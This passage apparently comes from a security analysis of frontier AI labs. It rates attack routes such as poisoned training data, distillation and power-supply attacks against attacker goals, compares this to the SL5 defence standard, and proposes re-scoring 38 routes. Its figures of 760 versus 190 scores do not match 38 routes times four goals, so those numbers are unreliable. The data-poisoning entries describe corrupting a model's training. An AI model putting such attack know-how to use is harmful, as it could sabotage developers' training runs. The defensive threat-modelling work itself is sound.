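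| Poisoned training data | Little use | Possible but difficult | May be enough | Could ruin a training run |
| Distillation | Copies behaviour only | Reveals a little | No use | No use |
| Attack on the power supply | No use | No use | No use | Causes delay; destroys only unsaved work |

The SL5 standard already does something similar for defences, but nobody has done the same for routes of attack. In the standard, Thiergart and colleagues start from a general US government catalogue of security controls and add notes on what each one means for AI, so companies that already use the catalogue can see what is different.

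The practical obstacle is expert time. Rating the same 38 routes for four goals would take 760 scores instead of 190. A team could reduce the work by rating a route again only where the goal would clearly change its score, starting with surveillance, poisoned data and physical attacks.
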